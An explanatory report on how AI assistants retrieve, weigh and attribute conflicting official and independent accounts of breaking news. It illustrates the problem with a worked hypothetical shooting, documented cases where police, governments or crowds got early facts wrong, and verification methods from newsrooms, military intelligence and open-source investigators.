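# How language models should weigh official statements against independent reports in breaking news

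## What happens when someone asks an AI assistant about an event that is still unfolding?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. People now ask these assistants about breaking news, meaning events whose basic facts are still being established, such as a shooting an hour ago or an air strike whose dead nobody has yet counted. Early accounts of such events often conflict, and one of them may come from the police force, army or government whose conduct is in question. If the assistant answers, it has to handle the conflict somehow, even if it only repeats the first account it found.

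### How many people ask

A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing fast. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of news audiences, 10% of respondents worldwide said they used chatbots for news each week. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source. A year earlier, the institute found 7% overall and 15% among people under 25, according to *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. A second Reuters Institute survey covers fewer countries but goes back further. Simon (2026), a co-author of that survey, reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 9% of people in six countries use AI for news,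 up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024.

Many more people see AI-written answers without using a chatbot. In Simon's survey, 57% had seen one in their search results in the previous week. But Google turns off its AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) for some news queries, particularly those about developing stories, and shows a row of original reporting instead. When the Reuters Institute compared searches about the Iran war, Google showed an overview for questions about the background but not for those about the latest news.

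Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% do so to get the latest news and 33% ask the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source is. The second use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Simon found that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers. In the Reuters Institute's larger survey, 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else trusted chatbot news. The two surveys covered different countries and may have asked different questions, so the gap between 72% and 44% is hard to interpret.

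### From question to answer

A model's own knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 is January 2026. Anthropic released that model on 9 June, more than four months later. A model's training data contains nothing about an event that began an hour ago, but it does provide background, including what such events are usually like and what people had written about the local police before the cutoff.

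Developers try to stop a model from guessing about events it doesn't know about. One tool is the system prompt, standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Anthropic publishes much of its own. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of Anthropic's page, includes the version of 9 November 2026, which gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. When Claude cannot search, Anthropic instructs it to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events and to direct the user to web search.

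In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The same prompt includes a short notice of these events. Anthropic adds that the notice is all Claude knows about the matter, and instructs Claude to confirm the events if a user asks and to look for newer information when it can search. Nothing suggests that the notice is wrong. But Anthropic is a party to the events, and Claude receives its account before any other, which could give that account more weight than later sources.

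The assistant then either searches the web or answers from memory. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for programmers, explains that Claude searches when a request depends on recent events or changing facts and answers directly when it draws on stable knowledge. Companies that build products on Claude can use the system prompt to make it search more or less readily, and can cap the number of searches. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* tells users that ChatGPT may search on its own and that they can also start a search themselves. But a question about an unfolding event can be hard to recognize. For example, "Was the man at the station armed?" contains no date or name and could also refer to an older incident.

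AI assistants have only recently begun to search the web routinely. For the Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’*, researchers asked ChatGPT and Bard (now Gemini) in early 2024 for the top five headlines from 150 news sites in ten countries. Bard gave no news 95% of the time and ChatGPT a little over half the time, nearly always with a message that it could not reach the site. ChatGPT returned current top stories for only 8% of the headlines requested. A chatbot that returns no news does not have to weigh sources, so the problem of conflicting accounts has grown as chatbots have become able to search.

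If the model does search, software then fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model, a step called retrieval. ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search companies, and may send narrower queries after reviewing the results. The wording of these queries can affect which sources the model receives. For example, a query containing "police", "shot" and "gun" will probably match articles that follow the police statement better than it matches a neighbour's post about somebody she knew by name.

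Business decisions partly determine which pages an assistant can retrieve. OpenAI ranks results by "multiple factors" that it does not list, and a site is eligible only if it admits the company's crawler, the program that collects pages for search. In the 2024 headline test, ChatGPT failed to return news in 86% of requests for sites that blocked it and in 20% for sites that did not. More recently, *Revealed*, from the British think tank IPPR, found the BBC among the sources of 52.5% of Google AI Overviews' answers to news questions and 36% of Perplexity's. ChatGPT, whose crawler the BBC has tried to keep out, drew on the BBC less than on the magazine Marie Claire. The Guardian, which has licensed its journalism to AI companies, appeared in 53% of Gemini's answers. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* calls these "invisible editorial choices". In breaking news, a model may never retrieve the work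 of the one reporter who has found a witness, because of a contract that someone signed or refused to sign long before the event.

The number of links under an answer is a poor guide to how many accounts the answer draws on. The audit *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per answer and Gemini 7.3, but both tools' citations clustered on a limited set of sites. The clustering can be strong for news. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports IPPR research showing that a single news brand receives on average 34% of each tool's journalistic citations.

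Most of the news outlets that AI search systems cite are respectable. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) rated as high-quality 96.2% of the news sources cited by OpenAI's models, 92.2% of those cited by Google's and 89.7% of those cited by Perplexity's. Right-leaning outlets made up 1.2% or less for all three, which could matter where coverage of an event splits along party lines. But these ratings apply to outlets rather than individual claims, so a newspaper that accurately quotes a false police statement keeps its high score.

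Some search results never reach the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes a short program to filter the results and keep only what looks relevant. A company that builds on Claude can also limit searches to a list of approved sites or block particular ones. If the approved list contained only government sites, the model would receive only official statements.

The model then has to reconcile the remaining handful of pages and compose an answer from them, the system prompt and the question. The assistants' makers describe no separate step for checking who told what to whom. An account can gain weight because it appears in more of the pages, or because the model has learned to favour a certain kind of source. Standing instructions may counteract this, but outsiders cannot read all of them. When the software developer Simon Willison went through Claude's published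 prompt, Claude told him that its actual instructions also included guidelines on web search and citation, which Anthropic adds when those features are on and does not publish with the rest. This is suggestive evidence at best, because it relies on the model's own description of its instructions.

Last, the model writes the answer, either attributing a claim by saying who makes it or stating the claim as fact. A link does not replace attribution. The sample answer in Anthropic's guide states the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date as fact and links to Wikipedia, which is fine for a birth date. But if an answer says "The man pointed a gun at officers" and links to a newspaper, the sentence doesn't tell the reader whose claim it is. Adding "Police say" does, and the link can stay the same.

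Assistants have often failed at this step. For the EBU's 2025 study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attribution) in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The models have changed since then, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Readers also do not reliably catch such faults by following the links. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of the Reuters Institute's respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Taken at face value, these figures mean that fewer than half of the chatbot users regularly did so. The others mostly have only the wording of the answer to judge it by.

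### Who controls an account

An official statement is an account issued by a government, police force, army or other public authority. An independent report is an account from a source the authority does not control, such as a witness, journalist, monitor or recording. The terms describe who controls the account, not whether it is true. For example, a police spokesman who gives the address of a shooting is usually right, while a bystander who reports six shots may have heard three shots and their echoes.

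The terms are more useful when applied to claims than to whole articles. When a newspaper that no authority controls prints a police statement, the claim is still the police's. Footage from an officer's body camera is a recording, but if the police decide when the public sees it and which part, its release counts as an official statement.

A source has a stake in a story if it gains or loses depending on which account people believe. Police who have just shot someone have a stake in the explanation of why they did it, but they have little or none when they report that a flood has closed a road. Independent sources can also have a stake, as do the brother of the man the police shot and an activist who has campaigned against that police force for years. Whether a source is official is therefore a separate question from whether it has a stake, although in the hardest cases official sources tend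 to have one.

State media are outlets whose editorial line a government controls, such as China's Xinhua news agency. Public funding alone does not make an outlet state media. The BBC is publicly funded, but its editors, not ministers, decide what it reports. The two kinds of outlet can look alike in an assistant's list of links because each appears as the name of a news organisation. A reader or model that treats Xinhua's report of a Chinese government statement as a second source counts the government twice.

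### A shooting, hour by hour

An invented case illustrates these definitions. Police in a large city shoot a man in the street, and over three days the following becomes public.

| Time | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Police say that the man had pointed a gun. Five news outlets repeat the statement. |
| Hour 3 | A bystander's video seems to show a phone in the man's hand. |
| Hour 6 | Witnesses disagree about what happened. |
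| Day 3 | The police revise their account. |

Suppose someone asks an assistant, one hour into the event, whether the man was armed. A search returns five articles from respectable outlets, and all five report a gun. They all got the claim from the police, so none provides independent corroboration, which is support from a source that did not get the claim from the first one. The assistant could answer yes and link to the articles, attribute the claim to the police with or without adding that nobody else has confirmed it, or decline to answer so early. Although the police have a stake in the claim, their statement could also be the best-informed account available at that hour, because they had officers at the scene and the five newsrooms may have had nobody there.

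By hour 3 there is a video that seems to show a phone, but it may begin too late or come from a bad angle, and in the first minutes nobody can be sure it is genuine. The model may be unable to watch it and have to rely on what others write about it. The five articles from hour 1 are probably still online, some updated and some not, so a search could return more pages that report a gun than a phone. Should the answer lead with the video, put it second, or leave it out until somebody has checked it?

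The witnesses at hour 6 are all independent of the police, but they contradict one another. An assistant that moved towards the bystander's version at hour 3 now has to decide whether to move back, and how far. On day 3 the police change their own story, perhaps because investigators have finished their interviews or because the video left them little choice. The person who asked at hour 1 may never ask again. What should the assistant have said at each of these times, given only what was public then?

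## How reliable are the first official statements and the first independent reports?

In the invented shooting, the police changed their account after three days. Real authorities have taken from a day to more than a year to change theirs, and some never have. Nobody seems to have checked a representative sample of first official statements, or of first reports from witnesses and journalists, so we don't know how often either is wrong. But there are well-documented failures on both sides and a few partial counts.

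### Official accounts that failed

After George Floyd died on 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police put out a release headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". They said Floyd had physically resisted officers, who handcuffed him, noticed he seemed to be in medical distress and called an ambulance. They left out that one of the officers, Derek Chauvin, had knelt on his neck for about nine minutes. A teenage bystander posted her video within hours, and the city fired four officers the next day. The Police Executive Research Forum (2023), a research body for police leaders, considers every statement in the release accurate. Someone checking the release sentence by sentence could therefore have missed the omission.

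John Elder, then the department's spokesman, wrote the release. According to GBH's *Police statements tell the first version of an incident* (2023), he worked from dispatch records and what sergeants told him, had seen no video, and denies any intent to deceive. If that is right, the press office issued a badly misleading statement without lying, because its spokesman was not at the scene and relied on colleagues.

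Two years later, on 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. State police first said that a school officer had confronted him outside, and the next day Governor Greg Abbott praised officers for running towards the gunfire. Parents told reporters that they had stood outside begging the police to go in, and some had filmed the scene. On 26 May a state police official conceded that nobody had confronted the gunman before he entered. On 27 May the head of the state police, Steven McCraw, said that officers had waited in a hallway while children in the classrooms phoned for help. Police killed the gunman 77 minutes after the first officers arrived.

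Abbott said he had been misled. McCraw blamed the chief of the school district's small police force, but a committee of the Texas House later counted 91 of McCraw's own officers among the 376 at the scene. The correction was much closer to the truth than the first account, but its source also had a stake in who was blamed.

In 2004 the Spanish government blamed the wrong group for the Madrid train bombings. On the morning of 11 March, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people. By early afternoon the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, had told reporters he had no doubt that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible. The UN Security Council condemned ETA by name the same day. ETA was a reasonable first guess. Less than two weeks earlier, police had stopped a van carrying about half a tonne of its explosives towards Madrid, and the Basque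 regional president, no ally of the government, also blamed ETA on the morning of the attack.

But by that evening the police had found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koranic verses. Ministers kept ETA as their main suspect until 13 March, when police arrested the first suspects in what turned out to be a jihadist plot. The government had backed the Iraq war against public opinion, so an Islamist attack was likely to lose it votes in a way that an ETA attack was not. Ministers erred more by being certain and slow to change their minds than by suspecting ETA in the first place.

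### Minneapolis, January 2026

Federal immigration agents shot three people in Minneapolis in January 2026, killing two. Each time, senior officials quickly described the person shot as the attacker. GBH's *Minnesota shooting of Venezuelan man is the latest where video evidence contradicts* (2026) compares those first descriptions with what came out later.

On 7 January Jonathan Ross, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer, shot Renee Good while she was at the wheel of her car. Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, accused Good of an "act of domestic terrorism" and said she had rammed officers. Videos from several angles, some filmed by bystanders, show Good telling an officer that she is not mad at him, and then the car pulling forward while Ross fires. It is unclear whether the car touched him. The Washington Post's analysis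 of the footage, published in *Trump aides declared 16 DHS shootings since July justified before probes completed*, found that Ross was able to move out of the way and fired at least two of his three shots from the side.

The videos are strong evidence against the claims of ramming and terrorism. They are weaker evidence on whether Ross could reasonably have feared for his life at the first shot, and that question has stayed open far longer than a news cycle. As of 19 September, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge anyone over the two deaths, according to Sledge's (2026) article on the local prosecutor's race, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms Over Minneapolis*. The investigations were continuing on 1 October, according to *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026). Good's family sued the government for wrongful death that day (AP, *Renee Good's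 family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*, 2026).

Border Patrol officers shot Alex Pretti on 24 January. A DHS spokeswoman said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and violently resisted when they tried to disarm him. Gregory Bovino, a senior Border Patrol official, said Pretti had meant to "massacre law enforcement". Pretti did have a gun and a permit to carry it. But the half-dozen bystander videos that investigators collected show a phone in his hand, and none shows him brandishing the gun.

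Three days later, the agency's own preliminary assessment reached the press. It drew on body-camera footage, and NPR's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti's death* (2026) reports that it did not mention Pretti attacking officers or threatening them with a weapon. According to the assessment, as quoted by the news site NOTUS, an agent shouted several times that Pretti had a gun, and two officers fired about five seconds later. A spokesperson told NOTUS that such notices are initial outlines and contain no findings, so the assessment was not a retraction. Still, it is hard to see why an agency would leave out an armed attack on its officers if it believed there had been one.

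In the third case, an ICE officer shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the thigh on 14 January, and Noem called the incident an attempted murder of federal law enforcement. Prosecutors charged Sosa-Celis and another man with beating the officer with a broom handle and a snow shovel. At a hearing on 21 January, the officer's testimony differed significantly from that of the two defendants and three eyewitnesses. In mid-February prosecutors asked the judge to drop the case because of new video evidence. DHS then said that two of its agents appeared to have lied, according to Michigan Public's *DHS says immigration agents appear to have lied about shooting in Minnesota* (2026).

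That was 30 days after the shooting. On 4 September a court unsealed a federal indictment of one officer, Christian Castro. He had fired through the closed door of a home, according to MPR News' *ICE agent indictment includes new details of shooting that wounded Venezuelan man* (2026). He is charged with lying to investigators, according to CBS News' *Unsealed federal indictment details alleged lies by ICE officer charged in Minneapolis* (2026). An indictment doesn't prove guilt, but in this case the government itself had abandoned the account its secretary gave on the first day.

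### Independent accounts that failed

After two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, users of the forum Reddit searched photographs of the crowd for suspects. Some settled on a university student who had been missing for a month. Early on 19 April his name spread on Twitter, where many people believed that the police had read it over their radio. A journalist at The Atlantic later checked the recordings and found no mention of his name. Within hours the authorities identified the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev. The student had nothing to do with the attack, and was found dead in a river a few days later.

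In this case, a rumour gained credibility because people attributed it to the police. A post that reads "police have named the suspect" is a claim about an official statement, and an assistant could check that claim against what the police have published.

A 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, on 29 July 2024. Within hours, posts on X gave his name as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had come by boat. Channel3Now, a website that looked like a news outlet, repeated the story. The police said the suspect had been born in Cardiff, and the next day they said the name was wrong. Rioters still attacked the town's mosque that evening. Because the suspect was under 18, reporters could not publish his real name, Axel Rudakubana, until a judge allowed it on 1 August.

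The police were right about the name, but their caution left people with little information. The public did not learn until October that officers had found the poison ricin and a file containing an al-Qaeda training manual. A committee of MPs later concluded that the lack of published information had allowed misinformation to grow.

Early press reports on the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza on 17 October 2023, often cited as a failure of the press, repeated an official claim. Gaza's Hamas-run health ministry said that an Israeli air strike had killed hundreds of people. Major outlets put this in their headlines, some with "Palestinians say" at the end. Israel denied it within hours and blamed a rocket misfired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six days later, the New York Times conceded that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims. In November, Human Rights Watch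 found that the evidence pointed to a misfired rocket of a type Palestinian armed groups use, and called for a full investigation.

Israel's denial has held up better than the ministry's claim, but some of Israel's evidence has not. A Times analysis found that the missile in a video Israeli officials had cited did not cause the explosion. Both authorities had a stake in who was blamed, and for the first few hours newsrooms outside Gaza could verify little that either said.

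### Cases where officials were right

Two days after the Boston bombing, CNN, the Associated Press and others reported that police had arrested a suspect. The FBI correctly denied it the same afternoon. In September 2020, many people in Oregon believed that left-wing activists were starting the state's wildfires. The FBI and several sheriffs investigated such reports and said they were untrue, although one sheriff's deputy in the state had been repeating them. After a man stabbed six people to death in a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024, social media users accused a 20-year-old student, and a television network broadcast his name the next morning. Police soon named the real attacker, a 40-year-old man they had shot dead at the scene.

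Police accounts of their own conduct have also sometimes proved more accurate than those of people at the scene. When an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, on 9 August 2014, several witnesses said that Brown had had his hands up in surrender, and protesters turned the gesture into a slogan. Nearly seven months later, the US Justice Department concluded that these witnesses were not credible and that the physical evidence fitted the officer's account. The department had no obvious wish to protect the local police, since it published a damning report on racial bias in the force on the same day.

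### How long the corrections took

| Event | First claim | What contradicted it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, 2004 | ETA did it | A van and tape; arrests | Hours to the first evidence, 2 days to the arrests |
| Boston, 2013 | A missing student did it | Authorities named the bombers | Hours |
| Laquan McDonald, Chicago, 2014 | He lunged at an officer with a knife | Police dashcam video | 13 months to its release |
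| George Floyd, 2020 | A "medical incident" | Bystander's video | Hours |
| Adam Toledo, Chicago, 2021 | An "armed confrontation" | Body-camera video | About 2 weeks |
| Uvalde, 2022 | Police confronted the gunman promptly | Parents, then police records | 2 to 3 days |
| Eddie Irizarry, Philadelphia, 2023 | He lunged at officers with a knife | Body-camera video | 2 days |
| Al-Ahli, 2023 | An Israeli strike | Israel's denial, then video analysis | Hours to the denial, weeks to outside findings |
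| Southport, 2024 | A false name | Police | About a day |
| Sosa-Celis, Minneapolis, 2026 | He ambushed an officer | Testimony, then video | 7 to 30 days |
| Alex Pretti, Minneapolis, 2026 | He attacked officers | Bystanders' videos | Hours; 3 days to the agency's own review |

When the police were under suspicion, the delay depended heavily on who held the recording. Bystanders filmed Floyd, Good and Pretti, and their videos were public almost at once. In the McDonald and Toledo cases, the authorities held the footage. Nieman Lab recounts that the first reports on Toledo, who was 13, relied on the police statement and an image of a gun from the scene. The body-camera video shows that he dropped the gun and was raising his hands when the officer fired, less than a second later.

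Police who hold the recording can also correct themselves quickly. After two days, Philadelphia's police commissioner withdrew the first account of the death of Eddie Irizarry, who had in fact been sitting in his car. According to NCJA's *Police lying despite video evidence called incredibly common*, officials explained that the preliminary information came by police radio and that the body cameras contradicted it.

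The authorities tend to correct false names faster, because they usually know who the real suspect is and can say so. Even a few hours can still harm the person accused. The table is also incomplete, because it contains only errors that somebody found. If nobody had filmed Floyd's death, the police account of a "medical incident" might still be accepted.

### What the counts can tell us

The closest thing to an error rate comes from Chicago. For City Bureau's *How Chicago's Fraternal Order of Propaganda shapes the story of fatal police*, journalists compiled a list of the city's 48 fatal police shootings since 2012. Pat Camden, spokesman for the police union, had given a first account of 35 of them. In 15 of those 35 cases (43%), evidence from lawsuits, video or other reporters later showed that crucial parts of his account were false or misleading.

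This design is much better than a collection of scandals, because the journalists began with every fatal shooting they could find and then looked for errors. But the other 20 accounts were not shown to be true, and some may have been false in ways that no camera caught, so 43% is closer to a minimum. The journalists also had to decide which parts of an account were crucial. The most important limit is that Camden spoke for a union, which is not a public authority and exists partly to defend its members. He went to the scene, talked to union representatives who had talked to the officer, and passed on what they said. He usually warned reporters that his information was unverified and once described it as "hearsay", according to Ward (2016), in *Nearly Half of Police Union's Statements on Shootings Are False*.

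The warnings did little good because the police department often said nothing for hours. One reporter told City Bureau that it was best to lead with the department's statement and use Camden's account to fill the gaps, but that on deadline his version often made up most of the story. In December 2012, an officer killed Jamaal Moore, an unarmed man whom a police car had just run over. Camden first said that Moore had pulled a weapon during a robbery. When another outlet followed up, Camden said he had "no idea if there was a robbery".

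*Adding Insult to Injury* (Burch, 2022) examined officials' first statements about people killed by on-duty officers in 2016, but only in cases where the person had posed no threat when killed. Officials frequently played down the force or described a threat anyway, and did so more often when the person was Black. The study can't show how often official descriptions of a threat are false, because that also depends on how often officials describe a threat when there was one, which is presumably very often.

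The same problem arises with stock phrases. A writer for Washington Monthly (2026) spent five years reviewing press statements, autopsies and videos from shootings at moving vehicles, and kept finding the claim that the driver had driven at the officer. The claim is sometimes true, but if police forces make it whether or not it is true, it is little evidence of what happened in a particular case.

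Reuters' *In six violent encounters, evidence contradicts Trump immigration officials' narratives* lists six cases in which evidence contradicted federal agencies' statements, and GBH's 2026 article lists five such shootings. The Washington Post instead counted shootings that officials declared justified before investigators had finished, and found 16 since July 2025. Judging by their dates, all five shootings on GBH's list could be among the Post's 16. If they are, evidence contradicted the official account in at least 31% of the Post's cases. This figure is rough because the two lists were not made to be combined, but it is high enough that nobody should treat a DHS account of a shooting from those months as established without other evidence.

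Applying that figure to police forces generally, or even to DHS indefinitely, would be a mistake. OPB's *DHS keeps making false claims about people* (2026) notes that law enforcement agencies often make allegations that later prove wrong, but that many DHS accusations stood out for their hyperbolic language. CNN's *DHS was quick to defend fatal ICE shootings in January* reports that after two more fatal shootings under Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, the department waited considerably longer to comment and softened some of its wording.

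Famous cases cannot show how often first police statements are false, because they don't reveal how many false statements go undetected. Police in the United States shoot and kill roughly 1,000 people a year. Suppose reporters expose ten false first statements about these shootings in a year. If those are the only false ones, the error rate is 1%. If reporters catch one false statement in twenty, there were 200, and the rate is 20%. The experts and campaigners who call the problem widespread in WHYY's *Evidence in Chauvin case contradicted first police statement* may well be right, but they are offering an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

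Independent reports are even harder to count. A police force issues one statement, which can be collected and checked, but the "first independent report" of a shooting could be any of several thousand posts, and it is not clear which one researchers should use.

### Does it depend on what the claim is about?

Authorities are plausibly more reliable about matters that they alone decide or can count, such as closures, evacuations and arrests, than about their own conduct. In Boston, the FBI correctly said on 17 April that nobody was under arrest. Two days later, police described an exchange of gunfire with Dzhokhar Tsarnaev as he hid in a boat, but within a week officials acknowledged that he had no gun. The Minneapolis police correctly said that an ambulance took George Floyd to Hennepin County Medical Center, but they did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck.

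Officials' accounts of their own conduct can be unreliable even under oath. Bovino testified that he had thrown tear gas at a Chicago crowd after a rock hit or nearly hit him. According to Axios' *DHS statements unravel as evidence, courts contradict claims* (2025), he admitted during a three-day deposition that nothing had hit him until after he threw it. He then said that a rock had almost hit him beforehand, but withdrew that claim on the last day.

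Official claims are safest when they announce decisions, partly because the announcement helps to make them true. If a sheriff orders people out of a valley, an evacuation order exists, but the sheriff's forecast of where the fire is heading can still be wrong. Even an authentic official alert can be false. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent an alert to phones across the state about an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

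Official counts are less reliable than official announcements of decisions. Gaza's health ministry was probably the only body able to count the dead at Al-Ahli, but it announced about 500 deaths very soon after the explosion and later gave 471, while US intelligence estimated between 100 and 300. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government kept its official toll at 64 for months. In August 2018 it accepted an estimate of 2,975 from a university study it had commissioned. Deaths caused indirectly by a storm are hard to count, and a low toll also made the government's response look better. An official count can therefore be wrong even when nobody else is able to count, especially in the first hours or when the number reflects on the authority.

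Agencies defending their actions can misstate even basic facts, such as whom they had in custody. Hola America News' *In Minneapolis and Chicago, footage and records contradict DHS accounts* reports that DHS first said two men injured in a December 2025 shooting in Maryland had both been in a van that officers fired at. After local police contradicted this, DHS said one of them had already been in custody in an ICE vehicle. On the day Pretti died, Bovino said the man officers had been looking for had a criminal history that included domestic assault. PolitiFact reports that Minnesota's corrections department disputed this the same day, and that a search of state court records under the man's name found only two minor traffic convictions.

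Officials can also be badly wrong about events other than their own conduct when they have no better information than anyone else. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor and police chief of New Orleans repeated stories of murder and child rape among people sheltering in the Superdome. Reporters later found almost no evidence for these stories. On the first morning in Madrid, ministers were also guessing about who the bombers were.

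The pattern is therefore only a tendency, and it is more useful to ask two questions about each claim. Did the authority decide or directly record what it is reporting? Would a different answer make it look bad? With an announced road closure, the authority made the decision itself, and a different answer would not make it look bad. With "He lunged at the officer", a different answer would make the police look bad, and the spokesman was rarely there to see what happened. Ferguson showed that a claim can still be true when a different answer would have made the authority look bad.

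Most of the independent sources who got Boston and Southport wrong were not there and were guessing from photographs or repeating posts, whereas the Uvalde parents and the people who filmed in Minneapolis were at the scene. Being at the scene does not guarantee accuracy, as the Ferguson witnesses show, and the independent accounts that have held up best rely more on recordings than on memory.

Many of the official accounts failed because another official contradicted them, as the police did in Maryland and the corrections department did in Minnesota. Another example comes from near Chicago, where an immigration agent killed Silverio Villegas González in September 2025. DHS said that the agent had gone to hospital with "serious injuries", but local police body-camera footage described in GBH's 2026 article shows him walking around and calling his injuries "nothing major". An assistant that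 checks a federal statement only against journalists and witnesses could miss the city police, the state agency or the coroner, who may have been at the scene or hold the records.

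## How should a source with a stake be weighed?

Journalists, intelligence officers and human rights investigators all have to weigh sources with a stake, and most of their rules for doing so are older than AI assistants. Nearly all of these rules call for recording who made a claim and looking for support from someone who did not get it from that source.

### Newsroom rules

The news agency AP requires its reporters to attribute any disputable fact that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves. According to AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the attribution belongs in the same sentence as the claim, and the reporter should repeat it for later details unless the context makes the source perfectly clear. An article on the invented shooting that opens with "police say he pointed a gun" could not later state as fact that he had ignored orders to drop it.

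Attribution is more useful when it mentions the source's stake. The Online News Association's *Sources* advises giving details that may signal bias, such as a manufacturer's funding of a study of its own drug. For a shooting, that could mean writing "police, whose officer fired the shots, say". Reuters' *Standards & Values* requires journalists to label supplied footage with the supplier's name, as in "U.S. Army Photo", because "handout" alone gives the viewer too little information.

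Reuters tells its journalists that two or more sources are better than one and that they should try to disprove a story as well as prove it. It says the best source on an event is generally a Reuters reporter or camera that witnessed it. BBC News' *News Online Guidance*, which dates from the 2000s, let writers use a report from a single news agency only with great care and clear attribution. One good reason for such a rule is that hundreds of sites may carry the same agency report, so a reader who finds it on ten sites has still found only one report.

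Reuters and AP apply their strictest checks to anonymous sources. Reuters journalists must weigh such a source's track record, position and motive, and AP routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material. It is reasonable to check named sources less strictly, because they are easier to hold to account. But police spokesmen usually give their names, so news outlets can publish their claims with "police say" and no second source, even when the police have as strong a stake in the story as an anonymous leaker would.

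AP's advice on propaganda is better suited to contested police statements. In *When and how to report on propaganda?*, Daniszewski asks reporters to consider whether the audience will take a statement at face value and whether it contains obvious falsehoods that they should point out. When a group claims responsibility for a bombing, reporters should check whether the claim is plausible and whether anything corroborates it. Daniszewski's examples are the Islamic State group and North Korea, but the same questions would have helped reporters on the first afternoon in Madrid or Minneapolis.

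*News Values* argues that the tests journalists apply before printing a statement as fact are mostly unwritten, are passed down by example and sometimes contradict one another. Giving a model a newsroom's handbook would therefore not be enough to make it weigh sources as a good newsroom does.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have long rated reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

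| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

*Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) explains that the letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number depends on how likely the new report is given everything else the officer knows. An officer can therefore rate an unlikely report from a usually reliable source B5, or a well-supported one from a habitual liar E1. In the invented shooting, the police statement at hour 1 might be B3, and five newspapers repeating it would not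 make it B1.

Officers have struggled to keep the two ratings separate. In a US Army field exercise that Samet cites, 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, and B2 made up 74%. Some matching is natural, since reliable sources send more true reports. But when Samet tested 37 army captains, only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. The captains also disagreed widely about what probability each rating stood for.

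When the captains estimated whether a report was true, the number rating its credibility influenced them much more than the letter rating its source's reliability. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) likewise cites experiments in which intelligence officers considered a report's credibility more important than its source's reliability, contrary to NATO doctrine. Other experiments have found that analysts give the two about equal weight. The 2024 paper proposes starting with the claim's credibility and then adjusting it for the source.

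That order suits breaking news, because the letter is a poor guide to a source with a stake. A police force that is right about nearly every road closure, arrest and missing child gets a high letter, and it keeps that letter when it explains why its own officer fired. The officer rating the report could account for the stake when choosing the number, but the code doesn't require it. Samet suggested replacing both ratings with a single figure for how likely a report is to be true, based on all available information, including the source's record.

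### Footage and first-day news

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* is a manual from the UN human rights office for investigators who gather evidence online. Investigators who follow it examine the source, the file and the content, and check that the three are consistent. They also ask what stake each source, official or not, has in the case, including who funds it, whether it has ties to a party, and how far its motives might affect its truthfulness.

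Such investigators would look for the earliest copy they could find of the bystander's video from hour 3, knowing that it may have circulated in private messages before that. They would read the account's other posts for signs that its owner was in the city, compare the buildings with a map, and estimate the time of day from the length of the shadows. A clip that starts too late can still be evidence, but the gap may reduce its weight. OHCHR also warns that untrained people who try to identify somebody from physical features can get it badly wrong, as Reddit users did in Boston. An assistant that answers within seconds will rarely do all these checks itself, so it mostly has to find out whether anybody else has.

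Wikipedia's editors, much like an assistant, describe events from other people's reports for readers who arrive almost at once. Their guideline on sources warns that breaking news often contains serious errors and advises editors to wait a day or two before adding details. An assistant cannot follow that advice when somebody asks an hour after the event.

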